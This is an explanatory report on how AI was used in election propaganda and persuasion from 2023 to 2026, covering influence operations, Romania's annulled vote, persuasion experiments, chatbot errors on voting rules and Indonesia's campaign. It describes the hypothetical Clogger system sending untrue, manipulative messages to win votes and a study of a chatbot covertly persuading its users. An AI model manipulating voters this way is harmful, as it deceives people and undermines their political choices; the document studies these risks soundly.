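- An operation concerned mainly with Azerbaijan, which OpenAI called A2Z, also commented on the European Parliament elections in France.

All four scored 2. Most of the Iranian, Rwandan and A2Z posts that investigators found had few or no likes. A2Z did seem to depend on the model, because the accounts OpenAI had identified stopped posting when A2Z lost access and stayed inactive through the EU, British and French elections.

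The case in the October report that reached the most people was a hoax about AI. In June 2024 a supposed Russian troll account on X posted an apparent error message suggesting that the account ran on ChatGPT, had been instructed to argue for Donald Trump, and had run out of credit. Many people shared it as proof that bots were everywhere. OpenAI's investigators concluded that the company's models had not produced the message.

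OpenAI has an interest in finding that its product did little harm, and it sees only its own customers. A state can run a downloadable model such as Meta's LLaMA on its own computers, where no company sees the requests. Some researchers had predicted in 2023 that even this would change little. Other observers with different sources agreed with OpenAI. In August 2024 Microsoft's threat analysts wrote that nearly all the foreign groups they followed had tried AI content, and that many had gone back to simple edits, false captions and stolen logos. US intelligence officials said in September that AI was speeding up foreign influence work but had not transformed it. They said a foreign state would have to get round the restrictions in commercial tools without detection, build good models of its own, or get its content to the right people, and they judged that foreign states were behind on all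 three.

### A Russian site before and after it adopted AI

The best evidence of how a language model helps a propagandist comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. Its journalists did not exist, and most of its articles came from other news outlets. The operators copied these articles at first and later had AI rewrite them. Reporters at the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023 as part of a Russian operation. Wack and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Generative propaganda* (not the interview study in Taiwan and India with the same main title).

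The Clemson team compared nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the change. Output doubled, while the articles stayed about as persuasive as before, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The doubling confirms the forecast about scale. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024) also found that GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as those written by professional propagandists. About 24% of Americans who had read nothing agreed with the claims in a set of real propaganda articles, compared with 47% of those who read the originals and 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions.

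On DC Weekly, AI mainly wrote the filler. A steady supply of ordinary news makes a site look real, so visitors are less likely to doubt an occasional fabricated story. The site helped to spread just over a dozen carefully made fabrications, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. The best known claimed falsely that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it. The damage came from these fabrications, and publishing more filler did not produce proportionally more of them.

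The network that published the most text also had few readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 on a network of about 150 websites, mostly under the name Pravda, that republished Russian state media and Telegram posts in dozens of languages. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project estimated its output at more than 3.6 million articles a year, yet its English-language site had only about a thousand visitors a month. NewsGuard suspected that the network was meant to get AI chatbots to pick up and repeat its articles. Most of the text was copied or translated, so even this network had little need for a model that could write original text.

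### Taiwan

China's operation in Taiwan looked more like the forecasts than anything in the US campaign did. Besides the fake Terry Gou recording of 13 January 2024, Microsoft found AI-generated news anchors making false claims about the private life of Lai Ching-te, the ruling party's candidate. Microsoft said this was the first time it had seen a state-linked group use AI content to try to influence a foreign election.

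Shortly before the vote, somebody also posted online a 300-page book, *The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen*, full of allegations about the departing president. Researchers at Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies Chinese influence, found that it served as a script for AI presenters, which read passages aloud in many short videos on several platforms. When a platform deleted a video, the operators could make another with a different passage and presenter.

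Goldstein and colleagues expected this kind of automated, varied content, produced in quantity at almost no cost. Lai won with 40% of the vote, and his opponents split the remaining 60%. Changing the winner would have taken a shift of several points, and the polls show no such shift.

China continued its propaganda afterwards. Wang writes in *Generative Propaganda Explained* that Taiwan's National Security Bureau detected more than 500,000 AI-generated or manipulated posts linked to China in early 2025. Reuters, which Wang cites, called them "controversial messages", the bureau's own phrase, so far fewer of them may have involved AI. Wang also co-wrote the interview study in Taiwan and India. Its main finding was that people who make propaganda with AI mostly want to save time, and that worry about deceptive deepfakes has drawn attention away from this more ordinary use.

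### Staged videos and copied news sites

Russia's most successful propaganda in the 2024 US campaign used older methods. Microsoft traced the false hit-and-run story about Kamala Harris to a Russian group that had filmed an actor and posted the video on the website of a fake San Francisco television station. Another of the group's videos showed supposed Harris supporters attacking a Trump supporter. Each video got millions of views. Most of the Iranian posts that OpenAI found got few or no likes.

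Another Russian operation, Doppelganger, copied real news sites, including those of *Le Monde*, *Der Spiegel* and *The Washington Post*. The copies' web addresses kept the outlet's name and changed only the ending, such as .ltd instead of .fr. The US Justice Department seized 32 of the operation's addresses in September 2024. Doppelganger used OpenAI's models, mainly to translate articles and write comments and headlines, but the deception depended on stolen logos and misleading addresses.

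Russia also paid for an audience. On the day it seized the Doppelganger addresses, the Justice Department charged two employees of the state broadcaster RT with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company, which paid well-known American commentators to make videos. According to the indictment, the videos had about 16 million views on YouTube, or roughly 60 cents a view. Spending less on writers could not have reduced that figure by much, because the money went to people who already had followers.

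### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election offers the clearest comparison between generating content and buying reach. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with single-digit support in most polls, won the first round on 24 November with 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off.

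Two days earlier, President Klaus Iohannis had declassified files from the intelligence services. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one user who paid $381,000 in a month to accounts that promoted Georgescu. Influencers had also received money to describe an ideal president without naming anyone, while commenters filled in Georgescu's name. The investigative outlet Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, which was part of the government, had paid for the influencer campaign, apparently to help its own side.

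In its ruling, the court listed artificial intelligence among the technologies that the campaign had used without transparency, but the files contain very little about generated content. Most of the clips showed Georgescu himself speaking his own words. The operators faked the clips' popularity, which led TikTok's recommendation system to show them to more people.

Georgescu would have missed the run-off if he had lost about 350,000 of his 2.1 million votes, or one in six. Nobody has shown how many votes the TikTok campaign brought him. The intelligence services suspected a state actor and pointed to Russian methods, but published no proof that Moscow had run the campaign. Many of his voters also kept supporting his side after the fake accounts were gone. Georgescu was barred when Romania voted again in May 2025, but he backed the nationalist George Simion, who took 41% in the first round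 before losing the second.

If the operation brought Georgescu even a sixth of his vote, it had more effect than all known cases of AI-written propaganda in 2024 combined. The case counts against the forecasts about text, because the operators spent their money on distribution, which language models do not make cheaper.

### From 2025 to the midterms

By late 2025 nearly every large operation was using AI. The research company Graphika studied nine of them, some linked to the Chinese and Russian governments, and found that all had increasingly adopted it for images, video, text and translation, often with poor results (NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025)). In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib of the detection company Alethea said that AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for "a lot more firms"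 to offer propaganda for hire. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes the return of a Russian group that the company had exposed a year earlier, which was now making videos with other companies' tools.

Audiences for this propaganda hardly grew. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, one of which tried to stir up American anger about data centres. PC Gamer said in its headline that the effort had achieved "basically nothing".

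The operators did get better at borrowing other people's credibility. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. Fortune (2026) found that its website had dozens of articles under the wrong authors' names and listed experts who had died before the institute was founded. One living expert learned that she was listed when Fortune called her. OpenAI judged that the operation had a small audience but could grow, according to Cyber Security News.

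Then, on 8 October, less than a month before the US midterms, the company reported an Iranian operation that OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) calls "Bogus Bylines". The operation had placed almost 100 articles by seven invented journalists in about a dozen real publications, all small or medium-sized. One of the seven, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelance writer. According to Mina's *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026), his byline appeared in a small Florida newspaper, on the liberal site Daily Kos and in Middle East Monitor. Instagram's public information about his account showed that it was based in Iran.

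OpenAI reported that the articles had fake authors, though the Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* has the word "hoaxes" in its headline. The articles were opinionated pieces about the Middle East and, after war broke out between the United States and Iran in 2026, about that war. The operators used ChatGPT to edit the articles and write the pitches to editors (CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026)).

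The output was also small. The first article appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), so the seven journalists together published fewer than seven articles a month, which one competent freelancer could write. The operators needed the model to write fluent English and deal plausibly with editors. The case therefore supports the forecast that AI would improve the content of propaganda, but not the forecast that it would greatly increase the volume. Unlike the posts of 2024, the articles had readers from the start, because they appeared in outlets with existing audiences. Nobody has measured what those readers thought, and most of the articles were about the war, not the midterms.

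The same OpenAI report is evidence against one of the 2023 forecasts. Goldstein and colleagues had described how Russian operations failed because of their writers. In one, invented journalists plagiarised each other until an editor noticed. In another, the operators hired real freelancers, who looked into their employer. Goldstein and colleagues suggested that a language model would remove the need for such shortcuts. The Iranian case fits that forecast, but the Russian operation in the same report relied on hired staff. The operation set up a think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, to damage Ukraine's reputation and influence local politics. The think tank's employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for, produced most of its original content. OpenAI called the think tank the most complex front it had disrupted in two and a half years.

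### The seven predictions of January 2023

These verdicts on Goldstein and colleagues' predictions are as of the end of 2024. The predictions have no deadlines, so any that had not come true by then are marked unscorable rather than counted as misses.

| Prediction | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More propagandists, and more kinds of them | Partial hit | OpenAI found new groups, but three of its first five operations were already well known |
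| Firms for hire become more important | Partial hit | STOIC was a company, and a marketing firm seems to have run Stop News, but nobody has counted the market |
| Campaigns grow in scale | Hit | DC Weekly doubled its output |
| Existing tactics become cheaper | Hit | Operators used models to translate, proofread, debug and invent biographies |
| New tactics emerge, such as personal chatbots | Unscorable | None of the 2024 operations described here used one |
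| Messages become more credible and persuasive | Partial hit | They had fewer language errors but persuaded people about as well as human propaganda |
| Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Unscorable | Nobody can count the operations that escaped discovery |

The reasoning behind the last prediction was sound, because investigators used to find networks of fake accounts by their identical posts, and a model can word every post differently. But according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, Meta said in May 2024 that AI had not hurt its ability to disrupt such networks, since it looks mainly at how accounts behave. CSET's researchers had recommended this approach in 2021, advising defenders to target the fake accounts rather than worry about who or what had written the text.

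Operators who use a commercial model can also be caught in a new way, which the 2023 forecasts did not include, because the company that runs the model can read their instructions. OpenAI used this access to follow up a Microsoft report on Iranian websites and found that the same people were posting on Instagram. Meta then linked the Instagram account to a 2021 Iranian campaign that had targeted Scotland, a connection nobody had made publicly before.

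At least three years after ChatGPT's launch, DiResta and Goldstein still discussed the new tactics as a possibility in *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School. AI had made fake accounts sound much more convincing, but it was described only as something that "may enable" more responsive personas and adaptive trolling.

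## Chatbots that persuade voters one at a time

Goldstein and colleagues thought propagandists might adopt new tactics, including chatbots that argue with each voter separately. Others worried that ordinary campaigns would want them too. At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, the Republican senator Josh Hawley asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether organisations could use language models to steer how people vote. Altman said the possibility concerned him. The next month two Harvard professors, the political scientist Archon Fung and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, described a machine that would do this.

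### Clogger

Fung and Lessig called their imaginary system Clogger. In an essay that Scientific American reprinted as *How AI Could Take Over Elections—And Undermine Democracy*, they gave it a single goal, to maximise its client's chance of winning. It would work like this:

1. A language model writes texts, emails and social media posts for one particular voter, and does the same for millions of others.
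2. The system finds out which messages change votes and sends more like them. It does this by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind programs that play chess and Go better than any human.
3. Each new message takes the voter's earlier replies into account, so the campaign becomes a long conversation.

Clogger's messages wouldn't need to be political. It might bury the other side's messages under sports news, or send a voter incontinence advertisements whenever the opponent was advertising. Its messages wouldn't need to be true either, since its only measure of success would be votes.

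Fung and Lessig thought that if one campaign had an effective Clogger, its rival would almost have to buy one too. The 2024 presidential race might then be "Clogger vs. Dogger", and the winner would have been elected because of a machine with no political ideas. This scenario depends on somebody building an effective Clogger, so it is a warning and can't be scored. As a forecast for 2024 it would have been a miss, because nobody has reported a campaign using anything like it that year.

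The learning step would also be hard because the secret ballot would hide each voter's choice from Clogger, whereas a chess program gets the result of every game. Clogger would have to learn from clicks, replies or polls, which are poor substitutes.

Fung and Lessig suggested privacy laws to keep personal data away from such systems, and labels on machine-written messages. One of their sample labels states that the message will raise the chance of a vote for the candidate by 0.0002%. The number was only an illustration, but at that rate one message to each of 100 million voters would gain about 200 votes.

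### Six milestones for AI in politics

*Six Ways That AI Could Change Politics* (Schneier on Security, July 2023), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, listed six events that would show that AI had changed politics. Schneier and Sanders deliberately left out an AI swinging an election, because elections are so complicated that nobody could prove it had happened. The later arguments over Slovakia support their reasoning.

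They thought all six milestones were achievable but set no deadlines, so a milestone with no known case can't be scored. The verdicts are as of November 2026.

| Milestone | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A legislature or agency accepts testimony or a comment written by an AI and submitted under the AI's name | Unscorable | Schneier and Sanders said it "won't take long". People use AI to write to agencies, but sign the letters themselves |
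| A legislature adopts an amendment written by AI | Partial hit | In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written, though it was a whole law and not an amendment |
| AI-written messages beat campaign consultants' recommendations in poll tests | Partial hit | AI has beaten human persuaders in experiments, but not in this kind of test |
| An AI founds a party whose human candidates win elections | Unscorable | Danish artists founded the Synthetic Party with an AI model in 2022, but it did not collect enough signatures to get on the ballot |
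| An AI earns money by itself and donates it to a campaign | Unscorable | American donors can hide behind groups that don't name them, and an AI's owner could do the same |
| An AI achieves the same policy in several places | Unscorable | Nobody has a way to separate an AI's influence from that of the people using it |

Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America*, an essay written before the midterms, cites an estimate that AI had helped write about one in five complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by 2024. The Porto Alegre case shows how hard the milestones are to observe, because the councillor who proposed the ordinance didn't tell his colleagues that AI had written it until after they had passed it.

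The milestone about campaign messages is the closest to Clogger. According to Fortune (2024), an official in Joe Biden's campaign told reporters that AI-written fundraising emails had sometimes done better than those written by people. But raising more money from existing supporters doesn't show that AI-written messages can win over new ones.

### What campaigns tried in 2024

The closest thing to Clogger that voters encountered was Ashley, an AI that made phone calls for Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania. In 2023 Daniels became the first to use an AI that could hold a conversation on the phone. Its maker, Civox, gave it a robotic voice and had it disclose that it was an AI, Tech Policy Press reported. Ilya Mouzykantskii, who ran Civox, expected to be making more than 100,000 calls a day "pretty soon". He said, "This is coming for the 2024 election in a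 very big way", according to The Nation (2024).

This forecast was wrong for the United States, though Indian parties did make cloned-voice calls in bulk in 2024. Matthew Diemer, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Ohio, tried Civox's AI caller. It made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes, but nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing that the caller was an AI, according to The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024). "Maybe people weren't ready yet for this type of technology", Diemer says in DT Next's reprint of the same New York Times report, *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*.

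The Republicans Asa Hutchinson and Francis Suarez and the Democrat Dean Phillips put chatbot versions of themselves online for voters to talk to during their presidential primary campaigns. In Tokyo, Takahiro Anno, an unknown independent running for governor, used an AI avatar to answer 8,600 questions from voters and came fifth out of 56 candidates, according to Schneier on Security's *The Apocalypse That Wasn’t* (2024). The same essay partly credits AI emails, texts, audio and video for Jason Palmer's win over Biden in American Samoa's Democratic primary, where Palmer received 51 of the 91 votes. Candidates like these could also use the novelty of a chatbot to get into the news.

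More than 30 companies offered AI products to American campaigns in 2024, but the campaigns were wary, partly because voters disliked such products, as Diemer found. The law was another obstacle, since the ruling on artificial voices that followed the New Hampshire robocall also covered callers like Ashley. OpenAI banned the use of its tools for campaigning, and it shut down a bot that a group supporting Phillips had built to answer voters' questions. That ban can't explain much of the campaigns' caution, though, because the *Apocalypse* essay calls its enforcement ineffective and says that campaigns used the tools widely anyway.

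Campaigns used AI mostly where voters couldn't see it. Biden's campaign tested AI for sorting the notes volunteers took after talking to voters. Tech for Campaigns, a progressive group, said AI had cut the time it spent drafting fundraising messages by a third.

### What happens when people talk to a chatbot

In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published large experiments on whether chatbots can change the minds of people who agree to talk to them. In the *Nature* paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran four experiments around real votes: the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections.

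In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people each talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, voters on the other side shifted by about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

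The *Science* experiments were much larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Across the versions the researchers tested, people whose chatbot tried to persuade them moved 9.4 points further than a control group. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would move people 15.9 points.

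These experiments tested each part of Clogger separately:

- **Personal messages.** Giving the model information about the person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added only 0.43 points on average.
- **Learning what works.** The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and had it choose among at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This added 2.3 points for models with downloadable weights and about 0.6 for commercial ones. A small model that can run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.
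- **Conversation.** Talking to the model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that it had written.

Fung and Lessig were therefore right about conversation and partly right about learning. Personal tailoring, which worried many people most, had the least effect. The most effective instruction to the chatbots was to give plenty of facts and evidence, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

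Many of those facts were false. Another model, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to explain why the models were persuasive. In one test the researchers told a model to make things up, and it persuaded people no better. Errors seem to be a by-product of asking a model for many facts at once.

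Lin and colleagues told their models to be truthful but found that inaccuracy was still uneven. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both papers, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that the chatbots were less factually reliable when they supported right-wing positions.

Chatbots can also persuade better than professionals. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved opinions by 12.9 points immediately after the conversation, and expert human persuaders moved them by 7.3. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points and the humans' to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

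A shift on an opinion scale can't be converted into a number of votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures.

### From paid participants to an electorate

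The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk, and in the election experiments they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. A campaign has to find people who will start the conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025; not the team that counted AI images on X) tested this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot for $1. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages.

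In a separate survey experiment, their chatbot raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower state rate for college tuition by about 13 points. Five weeks later the effect was about 5 points. Suppose that a campaign shows the advertisement to 130 million people, about half of American adults, and that a change of opinion on tuition is worth a vote:

- **Reach.** 73 out of 8,253 is 0.88%, which gives about 1.15 million conversations.
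- **Effect.** If 13 in every 100 people change their minds, that makes about 150,000 people.
- **Decay.** Five-thirteenths of the effect lasts until election day, which leaves about 57,000 votes.

The calculation is 130,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.13 × 0.38 ≈ 57,000 votes. About 155 million Americans voted in 2024, so the gain would be less than 0.04% of the total. Wisconsin, the closest of the states that decided the election, has a little under 2% of the population and would get about 1,000 of these votes, while Trump won it by about 29,000. A campaign could avoid the decay by advertising in the last few days, but that would raise Wisconsin's share only to about 2,600.

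Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that people who click on an advertisement are as persuadable as paid survey participants. Chen, Kalla and colleagues compared transcripts and found that the paid participants were more willing to engage.

They also estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each vote gained, against $100 for video advertisements. But they assumed that an advertisement works only 1% as well in real life as in a survey, while a chatbot works equally well in both. The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts. The median guess was 14%, which would cut the cost of video advertisements to about $7 per vote.

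A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience, because people talk to its product every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether such a company could secretly change its users' opinions. They built their own chatbot platform, recruited registered voters from three states, and paid them to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

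Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no ballot measure, the hidden campaign would have shifted about 1 vote in 100, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation about 21 in 100.

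The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The views of people who did see the arguments shifted only slightly more, by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. Users of the persuasive chatbot were also more likely to find it biased and less willing to recommend it.

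A company could do more than Velez and colleagues, who gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not retrain the model. Hackenburg and colleagues had shown that retraining could make a model more persuasive. A small effect could also matter in a very close election. But Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions, and people's views of presidential candidates should be harder to change.

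Voters seldom bring up elections with chatbots on their own. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and in about one in 10,000 the user asked whom or what to vote for, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. It also found about 20% more political conversations in states holding primaries in May.

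Some voters ask chatbots for advice, whereas forecasters in 2023 had imagined campaigns using chatbots to approach voters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of Nithya Raman, a city council member. Bass and Raman both reached the run-off, and Pratt did not.

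### Wrong answers to voters' questions

A voter who asks a chatbot for help can also get a wrong answer that nobody intended. Neither the Clogger scenario nor the milestones covered this kind of misinformation. Fung and Lessig mentioned that language models invent facts, but only to say that this wouldn't hinder a machine built to win votes.

For *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), Angwin, Nelson and Palta brought together more than 40 election officials and AI experts in January 2024 to put 26 questions to each of five leading models. Most of the experts rating an answer judged it inaccurate in 51% of cases and harmful in 40%. GPT-4 did best, with about one in five of its answers rated inaccurate.

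Some of the errors could have kept people from voting. Four of the five models said that voter registration in Nevada closed weeks before the election, although voters there could register on election day. Google's Gemini replied that no voting precinct existed for a postcode in a mostly Black part of Philadelphia. None of the five said that Texas bans campaign hats at polling places. Meta called the test "meaningless" because it used the version of its model for software developers, not the chatbot that the public uses.

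Later tests found fewer errors, though they asked different questions and graded the answers differently:

| Test | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Angwin and colleagues, January 2024 | 130 from five models | 51% inaccurate |
| States United, September and October 2025 | 497 from ChatGPT and Google's AI search | 8.2% and 6.9% with factual errors |
| States United, January and February 2026 | 402 from the same two products | No factual errors, but many incomplete answers |
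| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | 900 in English from six models | 12% inaccurate or outdated, and a further 16% incomplete or unclear |

*AI and Elections* (2026) reports results from States United, an American group that works on election rules. The second round covered only three states. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one candidate in 89% of its answers. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39% of all its answers.

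De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, chose ten states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which partly explains why they found more errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, and Meta's Muse Spark 61%. Muse Spark twice gave the date of the midterms as 4 November 2026, a day late. Across all six models, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55% when the questions were in Spanish.

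The models were much better at rejecting conspiracy theories. When de la Fuente and colleagues gave the six models false claims, none endorsed them more than 4% of the time. Similarly, in 2024, the only question that all five models answered correctly, in every expert's view, was whether there was evidence that the 2020 election had been stolen. Companies had prepared for that subject, but registration deadlines are harder to prepare for because they can differ by state and change between elections.

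Chatbots seem to do even worse on questions about election news. The research company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers that four chatbots gave about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

Connecting a model to current information should help. In April 2026 Anthropic reported in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that two of its models searched the web for 92% and 95% of test questions about the midterms. These figures do not measure accuracy. With web search turned on, one of the two models, Sonnet 4.6, gave accurate and complete answers to only 64% of the English questions in June. By 20 October, two weeks before the vote, OpenAI had built registration deadlines and polling places into ChatGPT, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). The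 data came from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan group that checks it with election officials.

None of the tests followed actual voters, so nobody knows how many people missed a deadline or stayed home because of a chatbot's mistake.

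## Indonesia and India, where campaigns made the fakes themselves

American campaigns in 2024 used AI mainly where voters couldn't see it, while parties in Indonesia and India put it on billboards, on television and on the phone, often with a label or in an obvious cartoon style. Most people who worried about AI in 2023 expected AI content to be hidden and to attack candidates, and thought countries with huge electorates and weak protections would suffer most.

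### India's rank in the World Economic Forum's report

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's annual report on global risks seemed to support the assumption about large electorates. The South First's *India faces highest risk of disinformation in general elections* (2024) wrongly reported that the Forum had ranked India first in the world for disinformation risk.

The Forum had run two surveys. In autumn 2023, experts rated 34 global risks and judged misinformation and disinformation the most severe over the next two years, with an average score of 4.7 out of 7. The national ranks came from the other survey, which more than 11,000 business leaders in 113 economies answered between April and August 2023. Each chose, from a list of 36, the five risks most likely to threaten their own country. Misinformation ranked first in India, sixth in the United States, eighth in the EU and 18th in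 Indonesia.

These ranks don't show which country faced the greatest danger. Executives in a country with high inflation and frequent floods might rank misinformation tenth and still worry about it more than executives in a calmer country who rank it first. The category also covered all false information, whether or not AI had made it.

Few of the Forum's statements about elections can be scored. Its claims that false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes" and could damage the legitimacy of new governments are warnings rather than forecasts. It did forecast that disinformation would become more personal and spread more through private messaging apps such as WhatsApp. This was partly right in India, where AI users adapted videos to the caste and occupation of the audience, although the videos were not necessarily false. The Forum's map also put Indonesia's February 2024 vote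 in March and showed India's whole population of 1.4 billion going to the polls, when about 969 million could vote.

### Prabowo's cartoon

Prabowo Subianto, the 72-year-old defence minister, was the favourite in Indonesia's presidential election of 14 February 2024. He had commanded the special forces, and the army dismissed him in the late 1990s amid allegations of human rights abuses, which he has always denied. He had run for president twice as a fiery nationalist and lost. About half of the 205 million voters were under 40, and many were too young to remember his military career.

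Prabowo's campaign now presented him as "gemoy", Indonesian slang for cute and cuddly. A chubby-cheeked cartoon Prabowo made finger hearts and cradled his cat on billboards, stickers, sweatshirts and TikTok. A Reuters story carried by Rappler describes a married couple, Adriansyah and Lusi Yulistia, who made pictures of Prabowo and his running mate on commission. They used Midjourney, an American image generator whose rules forbid political campaigning. After public criticism, the campaign admitted using AI, according to Chen's CNN report, *AI ‘resurrects’ long dead dictator in murky new era of deepfake electioneering*.

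TikTok posts tagged #Prabowo had about 19 billion views, or more than 90 for every voter. That figure includes real footage of him and posts by his critics, so nobody knows how many views the cartoon had. Supporters could use a campaign app to put themselves in AI scenes with him, such as a trek through the jungle, and the campaign gave its 15,000 online volunteers a platform for sharing AI art.

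The cartoon could work without making anyone believe something false, but Ika Ningtyas, who coordinates fact-checking at the Indonesian media company Tempo, told Rappler (2024) that it was a form of information manipulation. She said it drew attention away from Prabowo's past and from the nepotism behind the candidacy of his running mate, Gibran Rakabuming Raka. Gibran, the son of then-President Joko Widodo (known as Jokowi), was 36 and could stand only because a court had made an exception to the minimum age of 40.

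Prabowo won in the first round with 58.6% of the vote. A 19-year-old shopkeeper had told Reuters that she would vote for him mainly because he was gemoy. Inside Indonesia's *The great rebrand* reports that 61.6% of daily TikTok users were likely to vote for him, compared with 48% of daily television viewers and 40% of daily X users. These figures don't show that TikTok won voters over, because its users are younger and Prabowo was strongest among the young for several reasons.

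The same article calls Jokowi's support the most important factor. Jokowi was extremely popular, and his son Gibran's place on the ticket made Prabowo his natural successor. Prabowo took a clear lead only after both the rebranding and Gibran's selection, according to Indonesia at Melbourne, a University of Melbourne blog, so the polls can't separate their effects.

The blog also compares Prabowo's makeover to that of Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the son of a dictator. Marcos won the Philippine presidency with a softer image in May 2022, three months before Stable Diffusion came out. A good illustrator could have drawn a cuddly Prabowo, but AI made it easy to produce many versions and let supporters make them too.

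Other campaigns used AI less visibly. The consultant Yose Rizal said he had sold 700 legislative candidates an app that wrote speeches and slogans for particular constituencies, though Reuters could not confirm the number. Candidates most often asked the app to make them seem "humble" and "religious". Prabowo's team launched, and soon withdrew, a chatbot that listed seven pillars of Indonesia's state ideology instead of five. Nine senior campaign staff told Reuters that many of the AI tools in the election ran on OpenAI's models. OpenAI, which had banned the use of its tools for campaigning, said an initial review had found no evidence of such use.

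### A dead president and children who did not exist

On 6 January 2024 Erwin Aksa, deputy chairman of the party Golkar, posted an AI-generated video of Suharto, the general who ruled Indonesia for 32 years and died in 2008. In the video, Suharto asks voters to elect Golkar's candidates. It had at least 4.5 million views, according to BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign*. Golkar had been Suharto's party, and it now backed Prabowo, his former son-in-law. A Golkar official said her party had made Suharto's image with Midjourney and another generator, and his voice partly with ElevenLabs' software. The clips carried an AI label.

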